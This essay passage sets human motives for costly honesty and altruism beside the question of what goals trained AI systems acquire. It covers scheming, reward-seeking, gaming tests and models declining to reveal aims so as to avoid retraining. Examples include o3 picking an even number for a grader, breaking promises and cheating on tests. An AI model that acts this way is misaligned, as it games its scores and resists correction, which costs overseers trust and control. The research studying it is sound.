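Some people give up both their career and their reputation for a principle. In a 2010 study of major corporate frauds in the United States, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that 82% of the employees who had revealed a fraud under their own names said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure, or had lost important responsibilities. Their choice would be hard to explain if they valued honesty only because it brought approval.

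Byrnes thinks people want approval mainly from those they like and admire, which could explain why some speak out even when it damages their reputation at work. A whistleblower may lose her colleagues' respect but keep her sister's, or imagine the approval of someone long dead. This probably helps some people act without their colleagues' support. But one can always suppose an imaginary admirer, so the explanation could fit any sacrifice. Researchers could test it more easily by asking people in advance whose opinion they care about, then checking whether those who later speak out are the ones with admirers outside the firm.

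Frank's theory explains such sacrifices differently. A person whose guilt disappeared whenever honesty became too harmful to their interests would not be very trustworthy. Even if a reliable sense of guilt benefits people on average, some who have it will face a situation in which it ruins them. The theory therefore doesn't require every honest act to benefit the person who does it. The same is true of a learned goal, because a woman who has come to value honesty for its own sake can pursue it even when she loses the benefits that first attracted her to it.

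Helping strangers may depend more on sympathy. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 women watch another woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Some were free to leave after watching two of the ten shocks, and most of them should have left if they wanted only to relieve their own distress. Of the women who were free to leave, 18% offered to take Elaine's place when they believed her values and interests differed from their own, compared with 91% when they believed she was very like them. The result suggests that sympathy can make people want to help even when they could easily stop watching, though there were only 11 women in each group, and those who helped may have expected to feel guilty if they left.

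People who help others at great risk describe several motives. The sociologists Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews from the Nazis. In their 1988 book, they judged that about half had first acted because of the norms of a group they belonged to, such as a church or a resistance network. Another 37% had acted mainly out of sympathy for the person in danger, and 11% on a general principle. The rescuers were recalling events from forty years earlier, but these proportions fit an explanation that combines approval, sympathy and learned principles.

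The explanation is less successful at predicting who will make such sacrifices. Most people grow up being praised for kindness and feel some sympathy for others, but very few give a kidney to a stranger. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned 19 people who had done so and found that their amygdalas, which help process fear, were larger than other people's and responded more strongly to frightened faces. These donors may have been born with unusually strong sympathy, or a lifetime of attending to others may have changed their brains.

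## What the human case says about the goals of trained AI systems

Even a psychologist who knew every reward a woman received in childhood would struggle to predict whether she would give a kidney to a stranger. AI developers have a similar problem, because they train a system by scoring its work and adjusting its internal settings to raise its score. The goal of a system that scores well may be to do the work properly, to get a high score, or to achieve something else that usually accompanied high scores in training. As long as these goals lead to the same behavior, developers can't tell from that behavior which one the system has.

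Many writers on AI expect a trained system to want something else, because that is roughly what happened to people.

### The argument from evolution

Evan Hubinger and colleagues first stated the argument in full in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered a trained system that itself compares possible plans and chooses the one that best achieves an objective. Training keeps such a system because of its results, so its objective needn't match the one the developers used to score it. In one example, developers score a robot by how well it cleans dust from the floor, but the objective it learns is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. During training, cleaning the floor is the easiest way to get dust, so the robot cleans well. Later it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

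"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that a trained AI system may pursue a proxy for its training objective, and it uses humans as an existing example, since evolution selected them for genetic fitness but they pursue other things. Its explanation resembles economists' models of how preferences evolve. A baby that wanted only to spread its genes would need to know about DNA before it had any reason to protect its toes, whereas a baby that dislikes pain would not.

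Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their example, an outsider watching our ancestors might notice that selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, and guess that their descendants would one day make the richest food they could. The outsider would find it much harder to guess that people would want that food frozen, or that they would invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligent AI would want things nobody had intended or foreseen, and that humanity would not survive it.

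The human case is enough to show that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Because it is only one case, it is much weaker evidence about how often this happens or how strange the resulting wants will be. Someone who knew only that selection favoured getting energy from food would struggle to predict that people would like sucralose, which provides almost none. It would be easier to predict for someone who knew that taste buds respond to molecules of a certain shape. So part of the surprise comes from not knowing how the human body works. AI developers are in a similar position, because they know how they scored a model much better than they know what the model responds to internally.

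### Whether a lifetime is a better comparison

In essays from 2022 and 2023, Quintin Pope argued that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Evolution selected genomes rather than adjusting individual brains. Each genome builds a brain with some reward circuits and a way of learning, and the brain then learns a great deal within one life. AI training repeatedly adjusts the network itself, much as learning adjusts a brain. Pope therefore thinks that learning within a life is the closer comparison, and that evolution is more like a slow search for a good training method.

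On this view, a man who likes ice cream today wants something that his own training rewarded, because his reward system reinforced him for eating it. He therefore isn't an example of a mind that learned one thing in training and then wanted another. His Pleistocene ancestors never ate ice cream, so they never came to like it. He and they are more like two networks that learned from different data by nearly the same method.

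Comparing AI training to childhood learning instead of evolution doesn't get rid of proxies, since most people don't pursue the reward signal either. But people's goals match reward more closely than they match genetic fitness. Sex with contraception produces no descendants, whereas someone who values friends, food and praise usually gets plenty of reward from them. If AI training is like a childhood, a system should mostly pursue things that its training rewarded, and developers can choose what to reward.

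Parents can choose what to reward too, yet in the German twin study their own values accounted for only about 1% of the differences between children. Children also start with inborn drives. If Byrnes is right, a sister's smile rewards a boy because evolution gave him a circuit that responds to it. A network that learns by passing software tests has no such circuit unless somebody builds one, so similar learning might produce values much less like a human's.

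The comparisons with evolution and with lifetime learning may both apply, but to different parts of AI development. In an appendix to his forecast, Kokotajlo compares training a network to learning in a human lifetime, and a company's trials of different models, designs and training methods to evolution. A company that abandons a disappointing model and starts again is selecting among whole training runs, as evolution selected among whole lives.

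He adds a third case, a company with a humanitarian mission that has to survive in a market. Such a company often rules out anything that plainly conflicts with its mission, then chooses the most profitable remaining option. Many people who think of themselves as good do much the same in pursuing status or wealth. By analogy, an AI system might follow its instructions when they are explicit and pursue something else when they are ambiguous.

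### Much longer selection

People have known what inclusive fitness is for only two or three generations. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would happen if selection acted for much longer on minds that understood the concept. An AI model can learn about its own training while that training is still changing it, so it may resemble those hypothetical minds more than it resembles us.

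If strong selection for descendants continued for thousands of generations, and everyone learned about fitness at school, people who preferred status or leisure to children would become rare. But the people who remained could still want very different things. One woman might want to spread her genes, another might adore babies, and a third might have ten children because she wants her family to rule the country in five hundred years and needs heirs.

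If all three women have ten children who do equally well, selection can't favour one motive over the others. Their motives would lead them to behave differently only in new circumstances. If clinics began to accept unlimited egg donations, the woman who wanted to spread her genes would donate as often as she could, while the woman who adored babies might not bother, because she would never hold them. So longer selection would probably bring people's behaviour closer to what serves fitness, without necessarily making fitness their goal. But if circumstances kept changing, the woman who wanted fitness itself would have an advantage, because she could respond to each change as soon as she understood it.

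Carlsmith worries most about an AI system like the woman with plans for her family. Such a system, which he calls a schemer, would perform well in training because it expected this to give it power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so its good behaviour in training would reveal little about what it wanted.

### Three forecasts

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and two fellow forecasters, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, put numbers on these possibilities. They were thinking about Agent-3, an imaginary AI system that could do all the work of a research engineer. Each gave the probability that a kind of goal would feature prominently in a true account of its behaviour:

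| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reinforcement or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including generally useful things such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a system can have several prominent goals. All three forecasters gave proxies at least a 50% chance, but Kokotajlo thought reinforcement was ten times as likely as Larsen did.

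The main argument that trained systems will pursue reinforcement is much like Christiano's reply to Turner: any other goal will sometimes lower the system's score, and training will then push it towards caring about the score. Kokotajlo replies that such cases may be rare, and that training eventually stops. Some proxy might also match reinforcement so closely that no such case occurs. He also counts the human case as evidence against reinforcement as the goal, since few people are obsessed with their own reward systems.

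As an example of a proxy, he imagines that Agent-3 first learned to use a computer by playing thousands of games, most of which displayed a score. Years later, someone adds a score counter to the program Agent-3 uses to chat with colleagues, and it keeps neglecting its work to raise the number. Its developers never wanted it to do this, and raising the number brings no reinforcement. But doing what the developers intended would also have coincided with reinforcement in training. Anyone who predicts that a system will learn an unwanted proxy therefore has to explain why it wouldn't learn the intended goal instead.

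The forecasters agreed more closely that the system would pursue one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others, giving this a probability of 80% or 90%. Kokotajlo compares this with a person who volunteers for an activist group and works for a company. At work she forgets the group's politics, so she misses a chance to help the cause with almost no harm to her employer. If she were balancing the two goals, she would take it. The forecasters disagreed much more about whether the system would balance its goals against one another. Kokotajlo gave this a probability of 40%, Larsen 90% and Lifland 80%.

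These are personal guesses, and Kokotajlo says the group is extremely uncertain. They are useful mainly for showing which arguments the forecasters disagreed about.

### Motives that fit training equally well

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why such disagreements are hard to settle in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Mallen treats a model's decisions as the result of many patterns of thought, which gain or lose influence during training. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. To predict how much influence a motive will gain, we ask how a model with that motive would behave and whether that behaviour would cause training to strengthen the motive.

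Mallen's example is a model that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from another network, the reward model. Some of the tests contain mistakes, so correct code fails them.

Suppose a model's code is scored by ten tests, one of them faulty, and by a rater who gives up to five points and favors confident comments. A model that wants to write correct code passes nine tests and gets a rating of four, because it doesn't cater to the rater's preference. A model that wants reward gets full marks on both. But so does a model that wants power later and expects good scores to lead to it, and so does a model with two narrow motives, to pass every test and to please the rater.

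| What the model wants | Score in training | If developers credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| To write correct code | 13 | Declines |
| Reward | 15 | Accepts |
| To keep its influence after training | 15 | Declines, so that nobody retrains it |
| Power later, for some other purpose | 15 | Declines, for the same reason |
| To pass every test and please the rater | 15 | Depends on the offer |

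Training does not favour any of the four motives that score 15 over the others, just as selection did not favour any of the three mothers. Offering reward for harmful behaviour could identify the model that wants reward, but it would not distinguish a well-intentioned model from one hiding its aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously similar motives with different risks, such as wanting to keep one's influence.

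Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on the model's abilities. Suppose a model wants a high number in the file where the computer records its rewards. If it can't edit the file, it has to pass the tests to get a high number, and training strengthens the motive. If it learns to edit the file without changing the reward that training uses, it can get the high number without earning the reward that would strengthen the motive. Similarly, contraception lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having the children through which evolution favored that desire.

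When several motives score equally well, other influences decide between them. Mallen compares these influences to a person's prior beliefs, held before seeing any evidence. Training may favour motives that are simple to represent or that need little thought. The latter would count against a power-seeking motive if the model has to work out each time why a good score will help it gain power. On the other hand, far more long-term goals than short-term ones could lead a model to seek good scores. The developers' written instructions might also make the intended goal especially salient.

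A means might also become an end for a model, as it can for people. A model that wants power might spend so long doing nothing but earning reward that its original aim fades and it wants only reward.

Training does not always produce the motive that would score highest. Many current models probably finish training without trying certain ways of cheating, so training never reinforces that cheating. Similarly, if a woman has never taken heroin, her brain has never reinforced her for taking it. A model that wants to write correct code could therefore keep that motive even though another would have scored better.

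Mallen acknowledges that the theory omits a good deal. Developers test their models and discard those they dislike, which may select for good intentions or for skill at hiding bad ones. The order of events can matter too. If early punishment stops a model from cheating, the model may never discover a subtler form of cheating that would have been rewarded. Models that share a memory could pass ideas to one another, much as people pass on a culture. One reader of the essay thought its most important omission was reflection, and expected reflection to be a major influence on the goals of powerful systems. People, too, sometimes change their values when they reflect on them.

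### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

Researchers can separate some of these motives by changing what a model believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered "4".

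A single answer like this is poor evidence because models often suspect they are being tested. When the researchers openly stated a grader's preference, one model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore used invented documents to change the models' beliefs instead. The documents described what various people and institutions preferred, but never a model acting on those preferences, so the models couldn't copy the behavior from the documents.

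At first each copy learned about only one preference, and this didn't work. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that follows the grader could be trying to please users, if it assumes that the grader rewards what users want.

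So Højmark and colleagues set the grader against someone else. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred compact one-line code while users preferred longer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy read roughly 9,000 documents, half about the grader and half about the users. The researchers then measured

gap = (share of compact code when the grader prefers it) − (share of compact code when users prefer it)

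Shares of 70% and 30% would give a gap of 40 percentage points, meaning that the model favored the grader. A model that favored users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. The researchers repeated this with two other harmless style choices, and also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership and between the grader and an invented European law.

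They checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, the grader or the leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also tried it on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. That model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second cheating model showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

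Across 14 coding tests, versions of o3 from later in the training run sided with the grader more. Their choices between users, the leadership and European law changed much less, so they hadn't just become more obedient to everyone. The experiment on broken promises fits this pattern, with a gap of 16 points for an early version and 78 for a late one. In another honesty test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, the late version's behaviour also depended more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

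This is good evidence that training made these models more sensitive to what they thought the grader wanted, but it doesn't show that they wanted the grader's approval for its own sake. A model that pleased the grader to avoid retraining would produce the same gap, and the researchers deliberately count both motives as reward-seeking. The results also apply only to the kinds of task tested, and to versions of o3 without the safety training that a released model normally receives.

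In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Training a language model by reinforcement therefore does not automatically produce the effect seen in o3.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The two models' training differed in many ways, and one possible explanation is how varied the training was. Training reinforces a trick that works in one kind of task only on tasks of that kind, but it can reinforce a habit of considering what the grader will reward in almost any task.

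Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a separate trick for each kind of task, plus a habit of thinking about the grader that works in every task but starts out a thousand times weaker than each trick. Each round of training doubles the strength of whatever worked. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, both the trick and the habit have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still a thousand times stronger. If the 20 rounds are on 20 different kinds of task, each trick doubles once while the habit doubles 20 times, which makes the habit about 500 times stronger than any trick.

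The example assumes that when a model learns to think about the grader in one task, it becomes more likely to do so in all the others. If the habit didn't carry over, it would have no advantage.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer thoughts about reward are at the start, the more varied the training must be for them to take over. When rarity and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, an almost straight line separates the cases where such thoughts take over from those where they don't. So if the thoughts are ten times rarer, multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor is enough to compensate.

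Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general theory of why a trait becomes more common during training. The theory separates the pressures that act on the trait and measures each one, so researchers can test arguments they had previously made only in words. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the theory on several training set-ups, but a general theory of traits can't by itself establish why o3 and Olmo differed.

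If the prediction is right, training on more varied tasks would remove narrow proxies but leave a model's desire for reward untouched, or even strengthen it. In the maze experiments, researchers could stop a network from heading for the corner by sometimes putting the cheese elsewhere, because the proxy then failed and training corrected it. But a model that correctly works out what each grader wants gets a high score however much the tasks vary.

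### How models may differ from people

Varied experience doesn't make people seek the reward signal, because children never think about it. Models, by contrast, are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement begins, and their training tasks often contain visible tests. Højmark and colleagues report that the two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts from evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking.

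Models can also represent the grader without mentioning it. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of grading in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning referred to it. It also found that Claude Fable 5 distinguished internally between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. Suppressing Fable 5's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned. Being aware of a grader doesn't mean wanting its approval, but a model must represent a grader to seek its approval. The salience argument that explains why people ignore dopamine therefore gives little reason to expect models to ignore their graders.

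People also have some control over what they learn later. For example, a woman who values honesty can leave a firm that rewards lying. A model doesn't choose its training tasks, though it could still influence what it learns by refusing to try certain things, as in Turner's example of the robot and the reward button. But developers can see much of what the model does and change its training in response.

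Some differences make good values more likely in models than the comparison with evolution suggests. Natural selection could not aim to make anyone care about fitness, whereas developers can write down the values they want, test for them and try again. Models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have a concept of honesty before anyone rewards them for being honest. A child has to form the concept while people are already rewarding her for other things. However, the late version of o3 had this concept and still broke its promise most of the time when it believed that the grader preferred that it finish the task.

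The human case may also be less reassuring about reward-seeking than it first appears. Few people pursue the reward signal in their brains, but many pursue marks, money and approval. A grader's score is like an exam mark in that it comes from outside and the learner can find out how to earn it. The model that answered "4" behaved like a pupil who ignores the question because she has seen the marking scheme.

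A pupil who wanted only marks may lose interest in the subject once the marks stop, or look for another kind of score. Kokotajlo raises the same problem for an AI system that has finished training. It might look for a way to restart the scoring, or it might keep doing whatever would have scored well if the scoring had continued. A system that did the latter could seem perfectly well behaved for years, provided its graders had rewarded the right things.
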